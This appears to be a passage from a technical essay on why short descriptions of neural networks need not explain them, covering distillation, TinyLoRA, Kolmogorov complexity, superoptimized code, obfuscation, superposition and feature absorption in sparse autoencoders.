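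Another measure gives the opposite result. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 with five different settings and checked which parts of an image influenced the answer. At the level of fine detail, all five students did worse than a ResNet-34 trained without a teacher. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, since a unit can match a human concept even if the network's answer depends on the wrong pixels. But with both results, it is hard to say that distillation improves interpretability in general.

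### Teacher and student circuits

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the circuits of GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers, and its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. Both models had to continue a rising sequence of numbers with other words in between. The circuits for this task include attention heads, which move information from one word to another. The student had dropped one of the teacher's heads and combined the work of two of its later parts into one.

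The student also relied more on each remaining part. Ablating the head that detects numbers reduced the teacher's preference for the right answer by 33 percent and the student's by 88 percent. Haskins and Adams see this mainly as a loss of robustness, because the student has fewer backups. But it could help someone trying to understand the model, because there may be fewer important parts to find and ablating one gives a clearer result. This is probably the best evidence here that a smaller network can be easier to understand, though only for a simple task.

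Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the same two models on two other tasks whose circuits in GPT-2 are well known. In one task, the model must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student did nearly as well as the teacher, with 87 percent accuracy against 94 percent. A head in the student's fifth layer had almost the same attention patterns as the head in the teacher's tenth layer that compares the years, with an average correlation of 0.945.

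In the other task, the model is given a text in which Anna and Tom arrive and Tom hands the keys to someone, and it has to answer "Anna". The teacher was right 94.8 percent of the time and the student 35.2 percent, which is worse than guessing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no head in the student that does what the teacher's name-moving heads do. They suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's fewer layers, but they tested only two circuits in one pair of models.

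They describe the first circuit as having been actively remapped into the student. A simpler explanation is that the student inherited it. DistilGPT-2 started with copies of about half of GPT-2's layers, and the matching heads have the same number within their layers, as do the three pairs that Haskins and Adams matched. If the student did inherit the circuit, then understanding the teacher makes the student easier to understand because engineers built the student from the teacher's layers. A student trained from scratch wouldn't have this advantage.

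An explanation of a teacher network may not carry over to its student, even when the two get a high similarity score. Haskins and Adams devised a score for how well a student's important parts match the teacher's, and DistilGPT-2 gets 0.92 on the task with the names. Yet their figures imply that the student prefers the wrong name on average, in line with what Faumi and Sumanathilaka found. Ordinary distillation trains the student only on its outputs, not on how it produces them. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes training it to match the teacher's circuits as well, and reports that students trained this way use mechanisms closer to the teacher's and perform better than students trained on outputs alone.

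### What size predicts

Within the range of sizes that engineers care about, size is a poor guide to which of two networks is easier to understand. A pruned network must become easier to understand at some point, since a network with ten weights would be easy. But the networks in these studies are far larger than that, and they usually start to lose accuracy long before they become small enough to be easy to understand.

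Frosst and Hinton's tree shows that a model can become harder to explain without getting bigger. Averaging the answers of all the leaves, instead of using only the most likely leaf, makes the tree marginally more accurate. The filters and the file length stay the same, but in a tree with eight levels, explaining an answer now involves all 255 filters instead of eight.

Zhang suggests that pruning may be failing to help in the way people hoped because ordinary training organises a computation across all the weights, and pruning removes some of them without reorganising the rest. Networks trained to be sparse from the start have smaller circuits, perhaps because training can arrange the computation to suit the constraint. If he is right, the number of weights in a network matters less than whether anything during training favoured a computation with few parts.

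## How can a few bytes or a page of code specify a network without explaining it?

Even a heavily pruned network usually takes up megabytes, but the simplest way to specify a network, giving its name, takes only a few bytes. "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct" is 19 characters long, or 152 bits, and it picks out a language model with 7.6 billion weights, which take up about 122 billion bits at 16 bits each. The name works only for someone who can look it up, though it does indicate the model's approximate size and that its makers trained it to follow instructions.

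A hash reveals even less about the network. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes that look random. In practice, no two files people use get the same 32 bytes, so anyone with a table of hashes and files can look up the weights by their hash. Without the table, the hash is an incomplete description. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes and about 2^(122 billion) possible files as long as the weights file, so an astronomical number of files would match. With a table of a million models, 20 bits would be enough to pick one, because almost all of the information about the network is in the table.

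### One number for a whole dataset

A description can also seem short because of what people count. Many people judge how complex a model is by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in it. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a formula with one parameter, α, that can reproduce any list of numbers between 0 and 1 as closely as one likes:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α).

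Here x is the position in the list, starting from 0, and τ is the number of bits of precision for each entry. With the right α, the formula produces the outline of an animal, a recording of a man saying "Hello world" or a small colour picture of a frog.

Boué starts with a simpler version that works the same way. Suppose the list is 0.75, 0.125 and 0.625, with three bits of precision. In binary, these numbers are 0.110, 0.001 and 0.101. Writing their digits one after another gives

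α = 0.110001101 in binary, or 0.775390625 in decimal.

The first three binary digits of α are the first entry. Multiplying α by 2³ gives 6.203125, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.203125, which is 0.001101 in binary. Its first three digits, 001, are the second entry, 0.125. Multiplying α by 2⁶ gives 49.625, and dropping the whole part leaves the third entry, 0.625. This works because multiplying by two moves every binary digit one place to the left, so each factor of 2³ moves one entry into the whole part and brings the next to the front.

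The sine formula does this with angles. If θ = arcsin √α, then f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ)θ). The angle, measured in full turns, is a number whose binary digits move τ places to the left each time x increases by 1. The whole part can stay, because the sine is the same after any number of full turns. The only extra step is to convert each entry into an angle before joining the digits together.

For 1,000 entries at 8 bits each, α has to contain 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits. There is only one parameter, but it is as long as the data, so there is no compression. There is no learning either. When Boué encodes 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in an α of about 230 digits, the formula reproduces all 95 and then gives random values once the digits run out. Boué concludes that counting parameters is a bad way to measure complexity and that description length may be a better one. The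 decoder is tiny and would be the same for any data, so in this case no information about the data is hidden in it.

### The choice of reference computer

Kolmogorov complexity fixes the decoder in advance, but someone still has to choose it. The constant c, which limits how much this choice can matter, comes from a result called the invariance theorem. The proof is short. Suppose one reference computer runs Lisp and another runs Python. Any Python program will run on the first computer if one puts a Python interpreter written in Lisp in front of it, so

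K_Lisp(x) ≤ K_Python(x) + the length of the interpreter,

and the same works the other way round. The theorem covers only computers that can run each other's programs at a fixed extra cost. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives an example of one that can't, a universal machine that accepts programs only in tally marks.

The theorem helps little with a single finite object such as a trained network. Suppose a reference computer outputs the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the program is the single bit 1, and runs Python when the program starts with 0. On this computer, K of the weights is one bit. The theorem still holds, because c can be about as large as the weight file. The same construction works for any other network.

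*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) treats compression as fair only if the total includes the decompression instructions. Those instructions must be written for some reference computer. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" reference computers to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That seems plausible for ordinary programming languages, but the theorem doesn't define "reasonable". *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a reference computer amounts to choosing a code, and that a code is easier to defend as natural than a machine. If Kolmogorov was right, the difference between reference computers is negligible for a 15-gigabyte weight file but could easily exceed the length of a 26-byte description.

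### Random weights and a mask

A seed is a short number that a random number generator expands into a long sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a few bytes can specify millions of random weights. Choosing which of these weights to keep, without changing any of them, can produce a good network. The list of weights to keep is called a mask.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every weight in a random network a score. The network used only the 30 percent of weights with the highest scores in each layer, and training adjusted the scores but never the weights. They tried this on an image classifier with 69 million random weights, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With only the selected weights, the classifier got 73.3 percent of images right, the same as a smaller classifier,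 ResNet-34, trained in the usual way. Ordinary training of all 69 million weights gives 78.1 percent.

The seed contains no information about photographs, since the random weights came first. Everything the network learned is in the mask. Choosing 30 percent of the weights takes

−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits per weight,

or about 7.6 megabytes in total. ResNet-34 takes up about 44 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so this is a real saving, but it is nothing like the size of a seed. Ramanujan and colleagues also found that masks work best when they keep between 30 and 70 percent of the weights. They suggest that this is because the number of possible masks is greatest near 50 percent. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses a single set of random weights for thousands of tasks, with a separate mask for each, which would be impossible if the weights contained the solution to any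 one of them.

A seed can carry information if someone searches for a good one. *SeedLM* (2024) divides the weights of a trained language model into small blocks. For each block, it searches for a seed whose random matrix, combined with a few coefficients, approximates the weights, then stores only the seed and coefficients. A k-bit seed works like an index into a table of 2^k random matrices, except that the decoder generates each matrix when needed. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as using light computation to reduce memory traffic. The method is good engineering, but someone reading the seeds learns even less about the network than someone reading the weights.

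### Twenty-six bytes that improve a language model

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct better at mathematics by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Their method, TinyLoRA, keeps the model's weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which measures its input along one direction, scales the result by a certain strength, and writes it along another direction. V, U and Σ contain the input directions, output directions and strengths of the two strongest pieces of W. Each P is a fixed 2-by-2 matrix of random numbers that mixes these two pieces. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many matrices throughout the model share.

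Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each of 7,500 word problems from the GSM8K collection several times, and training made whatever led to correct answers more likely. Accuracy on new problems rose from 76 to 91 percent with 13 numbers, and to 95 percent with 120. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, reached only 83 percent with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues think it did worse because it treats every word of a solution as equally important, whereas a reward is a single bit about what matters. With four attempts per problem and three passes through the data, the rewards total at most 90,000 bits, which is still far more than the 208 bits in the 13-number update.

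A separate experiment used harder training problems and tested the model on six collections. Training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1. Full finetuning, which adjusts all 7.6 billion weights, raised it to 55.2, so the 26 bytes were enough for about two thirds of that improvement. The share varied a lot between collections. On Minerva Math, the small update gained 1.4 points and full finetuning gained 12.9.

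The gain from 76 to 91 percent may be less impressive than it sounds. In the second experiment, the untrained model's score on GSM8K is 88.2 percent, a figure Morris and colleagues took from earlier work. The same model's score can therefore vary widely with the setup, and some of the gain may come from learning to handle a particular prompt or answer format.

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models. With four trainable numbers, reinforcement learning improved the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points on a standard test, and a different search method improved it by 10.3. But with up to four numbers, the base models Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Morris and colleagues had used, gained only 2.9 points even with a much larger update. This is another reason to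 suspect that the setup matters, though it isn't a failed replication, because the two groups tested their models differently.

### What did the 13 numbers change?

Decoding the 26 bytes requires the whole base model, the directions in its matrices and the random matrices P. The 26 bytes are 208 bits, which can only select one of 2²⁰⁸ variants of that base model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already had the knowledge it needed, and that only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers. They found that larger models need fewer numbers, and that Llama models need about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have been trained on similar problems. These findings fit the idea that most of the ability comes from the base model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes reinforcement learning as mostly selecting among things the base model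 can already do, at a few points in the text where the base model is uncertain.

None of this is visible in the 13 numbers. A v₃ of 0.02 means "add a little of the third random mixture to every matrix that shares this number". With different random matrices, the same number would mean something else. Kulkarni and colleagues had to make sure the directions and random matrices didn't depend on which type of graphics processor they used.

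The change itself also has many possible descriptions. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained one vector for each of several layers and added it to the layer's activations, whatever the input. On most tasks, this recovered over 85 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. They then trained seven more sets of vectors, each at right angles to all the earlier sets at every layer. On a science test, the first set scored 67.5 percent and the eighth 62.0 percent. Other training setups led to similar vectors, so the vectors are not arbitrary. But someone who looked at only one set could easily mistake it for the only way to get the improvement.

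Small updates can still help researchers because they narrow where to look. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, studied similar vectors and found that the last-layer vector mostly affects the first word of the answer, making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a small update that recovered 73 to 90 percent of the performance of a fully finetuned reasoning model. They found that its activations were about as interpretable as ordinary neurons and responded to specific kinds of reasoning. Both groups had to study how the update interacts with the base model to learn this, and Ward and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the update's activations.

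A short update also makes it possible to prove something about new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used the fact that there are only about 2^C possible updates of C bits, so it is unlikely that any of them does well on thousands of training problems by luck. If one tests the model many times on each of m training problems, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

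accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

For an update of 208 bits, 7,500 problems and δ = 0.05, the accuracy on new problems is at most about 10 percentage points lower than on the training problems. For an update of three million 16-bit numbers, the formula would subtract more than 4,000 points, so it would guarantee nothing. The base model doesn't count towards C as long as its makers finished it without using the training problems. If they did use them, the guarantee could fail. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to average accuracy and doesn't show which problems the model will get wrong or why.

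### A page of training code

Lillicrap and Kording say that researchers clearly understand the short code behind an image classifier and teach it to students, but that nobody they know feels they understand how the trained network works.

Among other things, the code leaves out the information in the training data. ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images take up more than 100 gigabytes, while the weights of a typical classifier trained on them take up about 100 megabytes. So the code is a short description of the weights only if the decoder already has the images. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone could communicate all this information to another person. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, and people know similar things about thousands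 of kinds of objects. Someone who heard the contents and label of every image read out still wouldn't grasp them as a whole.

Games are a cleaner example, because a program can learn Go by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did. The training data then follow from the rules. The code, the rules and a random seed specify the trained network, at least if the decoder does its arithmetic in exactly the same way. The decoder still has to play millions of games to reproduce the network.

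A description of how to learn Go can be short even if there is no short description of how to play it well. Lillicrap and Kording compare Go with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to write down the rules of good play in Go, mostly without success, because any small set of rules leaves a lot to learn.

### How to count the work

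Kolmogorov complexity ignores this work, because it counts only a program's length and not its running time. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth. In one common version, the depth of an object x is

depth_s(x) = the smallest t(p) among programs p that output x and have |p| ≤ K(x) + s,

where |p| is the program's length in bits, t(p) is the number of steps it takes and s is a margin that one chooses. In other words, it is the running time of the fastest program that is nearly as short as the shortest. A simple loop prints the string 010101 and so on quickly, so that string is shallow. A random string is shallow too, because its shortest program just copies it out. An object is deep if it has a short description but all of its nearly shortest descriptions take a long time to unpack.

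The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined length and time in a single number:

Kt(x) = the smallest |p| + log₂ t(p) among programs p that output x.

The logarithm comes from counting the steps in a search. Someone who tries all programs in order of length has to try about 2^|p| of them before reaching p. If each gets t(p) steps, the whole search takes 2^(|p| + log₂ t(p)) steps.

Levin's measure and logical depth treat a Go network very differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training code takes up 80,000 bits and runs for 10²¹ steps, and that the finished network has 20 million weights of 16 bits each. A program that simply lists the weights is about 320 million bits long and runs almost immediately. In Levin's measure, the long training run adds only about 70 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 10²¹, so the training code counts as about 4,000 times simpler than the list. If no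 program of similar length produces the weights faster, their logical depth is 10²¹ steps, and it falls to almost nothing only when the margin s is large enough to allow the list. It is usually impossible to prove whether such a faster program exists.

Depth helps explain why someone can read the training code without learning how the network plays. But a description that takes little work to decode isn't necessarily readable. The list of weights needs hardly any decoding, and nobody understands it. Neither measure is meant to predict what a person can read, or to separate structure from noise, as some other measures are.

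### What can a theory of training explain?

Training code does help to explain why certain kinds of networks arise and how to change them. Lillicrap and Kording think this is the best understanding of neural networks anyone currently has, and suggest that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Their case would be stronger if people could predict the results of training without running it.

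Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, and call it learning mechanics. They point out that training is hard to understand because it is so complex, even though researchers can record every weight, activation and update. They therefore want a theory that describes overall statistics, as physics does for gases, and don't expect it to describe everything.

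Researchers can already explain parts of how training works. Training usually adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. With the simplest training method, if one doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and takes half as many steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path. Theorists have explained this rule by treating training as a continuous process with random noise. Engineers can use another result to scale the learning rate with the width of a network, so that they can find a good value on a small network and use it on a large one. These count as explanations because they let people predict what will happen in a training run they haven't tried, but they explain the training procedure rather than the network it produces.

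Simon and colleagues admit that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer important questions about meaning. They compare it to physics, and interpretability to biology. They hope it will help interpretability researchers by showing when common assumptions hold, such as that features correspond to directions, and by explaining how mechanisms form during training. That could make it much easier to know what to look for, but someone would still have to examine a particular network to find out why it called a particular photograph a dog. Running the code again with the same seed only produces the same weights, and a different seed produces different weights, which might reach the same answer in a different way.

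How much this matters depends on how similar trained networks are. If networks trained on similar data nearly always learned the same mechanisms, a good theory might predict many of them. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks get larger and better. They also cite recent work showing that this finding depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

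Lillicrap and Kording don't rule out a compact description of a trained network either. They imagine an intermediate language in which people could write a strong image classifier or Go program without training it. They also think this might be impossible for complex tasks, in which case they would like researchers to look for a proof.

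## Why is the shortest program often hard to read?

Even if a compact program for playing Go exists, someone who found it might not be able to follow it. Programmers have found short programs hard to follow for much simpler tasks. In *Superoptimizer* (1987), Massalin described a tool that finds the shortest machine code for a given function. It tries every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, until one works. Most wrong programs fail on the first or second test input, so the tool could check 50,000 programs per second, but finding a 12-instruction program still took several hours.

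One of Massalin's examples is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. In C, each case takes one short line. A standard compiler turned this into nine instructions for the Motorola 68020 processor. Massalin thought most programmers would need eight and clever ones six, but the superoptimizer found a program with four.

The program uses two registers, which hold one number each, and an extra bit called the carry. An addition sets the carry to 1 if the result is too long for the register, and a subtraction does so if it has to borrow. Negative numbers start with a 1 in binary, so doubling them always sets the carry to 1. The first register starts with x, and the answer ends up in the second.

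| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the first register to itself | −10, carry 1 | 0, carry 0 | 14, carry 0 |
| Subtract the second register and the carry from the second register | −1, carry 1 | 0, carry 0 | 0, carry 0 |
| Subtract the first register and the carry from zero | 9, carry 1 | 0, carry 0 | −14, carry 1 |
| Add the second register and the carry to the second register | −1 | 0 | 1 |

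The program never compares x with anything. The 9 and the −14 in the third row are by-products, and only the carry from that step matters.

Massalin takes more than 100 words to explain these eight bytes of code, and the explanation is still easy to misread. Massalin writes that the third instruction sets the carry if and only if the first register "was nonzero". A reader could take this to mean nonzero just before that instruction runs, which gives the right answer for almost every number. But the most negative 32-bit number, −2,147,483,648, becomes 0 when doubled, so the reader would expect no carry and a final answer of −2. The program correctly returns −1, because the third instruction also subtracts the carry left by the second, and so sets the carry even though the first register holds 0.

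The short program is also hard to edit. Making the C version return 2 for positive numbers only requires changing a 1 to a 2, but the four-instruction version contains no 1. A reader can find out what the C version does with negative numbers by reading the line that handles them, but in the short version every instruction affects the result in every case.

### Why shortest programs have so few patterns

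Shortest programs can't contain much repetition, for a general reason. Let p be the shortest program that outputs some object x, and suppose that a much shorter program q outputs p. Then "run q, then run whatever it outputs" would also produce x, and would be shorter than p, which is impossible. So

K(p) ≥ |p| − c,

where c is the small cost of the instruction to run q's output. In other words, nobody can compress a shortest program by more than a few bits. Readable code is usually easy to compress, because it has descriptive names, a regular layout and similar ways of doing similar things. These let a reader guess what comes next and notice mistakes.

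The shortest program is sometimes easy to read. The line of Python that prints 01 half a million times is probably close to the shortest for its string, and anyone who knows a little Python can read it. Readability also depends on familiarity. But a search for short programs doesn't favor the readable ones.

Massalin still learned a lot from the superoptimizer's programs. The first two instructions of the sign program turn the sign of a number into −1 or 0, and they also appear in a program for absolute values. A three-instruction sequence that selects one of two values appears in the programs that find the larger and the smaller of two numbers. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such idioms for building other short programs.

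A program that converts decimal digits into an ordinary binary number is an even better example. Some computers store each decimal digit in four bits, so 47 becomes 4 × 16 + 7 = 71. The obvious way to undo this is to separate the digits, multiply the first by 10 and add the second. The superoptimizer's program instead computes

71 − 3 × (64 / 8) = 47,

where 64 is the part of 71 that comes from the first digit. This works because each ten has been counted as 16, so the program only has to subtract 6 for each one. Massalin then used the tool to build a converter for eight digits, and its first section turned out to apply the same trick to four pairs of digits at once. Once someone has worked out why a short program works, it can be a good explanation of a method that they might never have thought of.

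These programs are short partly for reasons that depend more on the processor than on the function. On the Intel 8086, the sign function takes only three instructions because one of them copies a number's sign into another register. Massalin thought the tool was best used to shorten small sections of a program while keeping the overall logic that makes the program maintainable.

### The smallest circuit as an obfuscation

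Programmers sometimes obfuscate code, meaning they make it hard to read on purpose. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) compares several definitions of obfuscation for circuits, which are programs made of AND, OR and NOT gates. An indistinguishability obfuscator O rewrites a circuit without changing its function. If circuits C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish O(C₁) from O(C₂).

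One such obfuscator simply replaces a circuit with the smallest circuit that computes the same function. If several are equally small, it picks the first in alphabetical order. The proof is very short. Two circuits with the same function have the same list of equivalent circuits, so they have the same first smallest one. Their obfuscated versions are therefore identical, and no test of any kind can tell them apart. For example, these two circuits have four gates each:

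(a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b)

(a OR b) AND (a OR NOT b)

Both always output a, so the smallest equivalent circuit has no gates and just passes a through. Someone who sees only this circuit can't tell which of the two it came from.

This obfuscator isn't practical, because nobody knows an efficient way to find the smallest circuit. (One would exist if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) But it shows what happens when one compresses behaviour alone. Suppose two networks add the same range of numbers, one using a stored table and the other by carrying. If someone converted each to a circuit with the same inputs and outputs, then found the smallest equivalent of each, the two smallest circuits would be identical. They might use either method or a third, and would contain no evidence of how either network had worked.

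The smallest circuit can still reveal a lot about the function. Goldwasser and Rothblum give an example of this with decision diagrams instead of general circuits. A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests the bits of its input in a fixed order, and each function has exactly one smallest diagram, which a computer can find quickly. So replacing a diagram with the smallest equivalent one obfuscates it efficiently and perfectly hides which diagram one started with.

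Now suppose the function checks a 40-bit password, returning 1 for the right password and 0 for everything else. Someone who could only try inputs would need about 550 billion guesses on average. But the smallest diagram is a chain of 40 questions, one for each bit, and anyone can read the password from the answers that lead to 1. The shortest description is very readable here, even though it is technically an obfuscation.

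Lu, Mazor and colleagues prove in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator has to make some circuits larger, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. For circuits with s gates, the increase is at least proportional to s/log s. So code can be hard to read because it contains nothing redundant, or because somebody added material to hide how it works.

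### Superposition

Neural networks also do some compression of their own. Superposition saves neurons at the cost of occasional errors. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, A, B and C, with three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

When several features are active, the layer's activations are the sum of those features' directions. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero.

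| Active features | Activations | Readings for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is active, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are. If each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, more than one is active on only 0.7 percent, so the network uses a third fewer neurons and rarely makes a mistake.

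But this makes the neurons harder to read. The first neuron has the value −0.5 whether B or C is active, so someone who looks at it alone can't tell which. They also need the second neuron's value and the three directions. The next layer has those directions in its weights, but nobody has labelled them.

### Compressing a program with a known mechanism

With real networks, researchers usually don't know the right features in advance, so it is hard to tell what compression has done to them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by compiling a human-readable program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One of the paper's programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are x. Given "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network passes information between layers in 14 dimensions, each with a known meaning. Twelve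 represent the input, one marks whether the current letter is an x, and one contains the answer.

They then compressed the 14 dimensions into fewer, using a single matrix that maps between the large space and the small one. They trained only this matrix, so that the compressed network would match the original's output at every layer as well as its final output. With six dimensions, the compressed network did the task essentially as well as the original.

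With eight dimensions, the features that matter most for the answer largely kept their own dimensions. The features for the letters a, b and c disappeared, since the program only checks whether a letter is an x. The features for different positions in the text overlapped, presumably because no two of them are ever active at once. Lindner and colleagues point out that they could work this out only because they knew the 14 original features. Someone with only the compressed network would first have to find those features.

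Compression also changed how a second program worked. This program sorts a list by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one, then using that count as the number's position in the sorted list. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original used a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed network seems to have used a single dimension whose value depended on the position.

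This change is fairly mild, because the network probably still finds each number's position and moves it there, and a single dimension may even be easier to read. Still, Lindner and colleagues conclude that the original program no longer exactly describes the compressed network. The change happened even though training explicitly rewarded the network for keeping each layer's output the same. Most compression methods have no such reward, so they could change the mechanism much more.

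### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition, but they also look for short descriptions, and this causes a problem of its own. A common version of their training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where x is the network's activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, each z is the strength of one dictionary entry and λ sets how much sparsity matters. The entries are directions of length 1, and their strengths can't be negative.

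Suppose a language model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with directions s and h at right angles. On the word "short", both features are active and the activation is s + h. A dictionary with the entries s and h uses both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second entry is instead (s + h)/√2, that entry alone can reconstruct the activation at strength √2, about 1.41. Both dictionaries have two entries and reconstruct everything perfectly, so training that penalizes total strength favors the second. If each active entry takes 22 bits to record, this saves 22 bits every time "short" appears.

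As a result, the entry for words that start with S no longer responds to "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In Sharkey's terms, absorption makes the mathematical description shorter but the semantic one longer, since an accurate label would have to be "starts with S, except *short*". A real entry may have many such exceptions, and nobody knows them in advance.

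Chanin and colleagues first showed this with four artificial features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder found all four perfectly. When one feature could be active only if a second, broader feature was also active, the entry for the broader feature was inactive whenever the narrower feature was active.

They then found the same thing in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One entry seemed to detect words that start with S but did not respond to "short", while another responded specifically to "short". The "short" entry's direction was only about a fifth as similar to "starts with S" as the first entry's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" entry made the model much less likely to say that "short" starts with S. When they removed the "starts with S" part of the entry's direction before ablating it, the effect disappeared.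 This is strong evidence that the "starts with S" information had moved into the entry for "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries, which give the shortest record of each activation.

Sparsity can also merge features that have no such hierarchy. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "red triangle" entry in place of separate entries for "red" and "triangle". With ten colours and ten shapes, separate entries would need a dictionary of 20 with two active at a time, while combined entries would need 100 with one active. Training doesn't penalize dictionary size, so it tends to favour the combinations if there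 is room for them.

### Is absorption the network's fault or the tool's?

Absorption is not evidence that a model lacks a general feature for words that start with S. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that no entry in an optimal dictionary turns on only while another is active. A feature for "short" should do exactly that if there is also one for "starts with S", so the training objective rules out the correct answer, whatever the model does internally. Dorrell also shows that extremely wide dictionaries keep splitting concepts until every distinct direction in the data has its own entry, which is close to the useless dictionary with one entry for every input.

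These results describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known features. None recovered all the features, and none merged them as theory predicts for an optimal dictionary. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but only a small share of the true features had a matching dictionary entry. So an autoencoder can describe data accurately and sparsely without finding the true features, even when absorption isn't the cause.

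The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues. Training pushes the first few entries in its dictionary to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, and does the same for a series of larger sets, each containing the previous one. If an early entry for female words didn't respond to "Lily", the small set would reconstruct that name badly, because it can't use a later entry for "Lily". In ordinary autoencoders for a small model trained on children's stories, the entry for female words responded to "Lily" in a dictionary of 300 entries, but the matching entry in a dictionary of 1,000 did not. Matryoshka training reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

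It didn't eliminate the problem. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to improve on it by replacing 30 percent of the words and word pieces in the training text with "...", so that features would appear together less regularly. They measured absorption with a score from *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. A higher score means less absorption. For Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

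| Active entries | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped when few entries were active and hurt slightly when many were. But using 160 entries instead of 20 helped more than masking did, and the autoencoder also reconstructed 70 percent of the variance instead of 54 percent. By this measure, at least, the longer description was more readable, although a reader would have eight times as many entries to look at.

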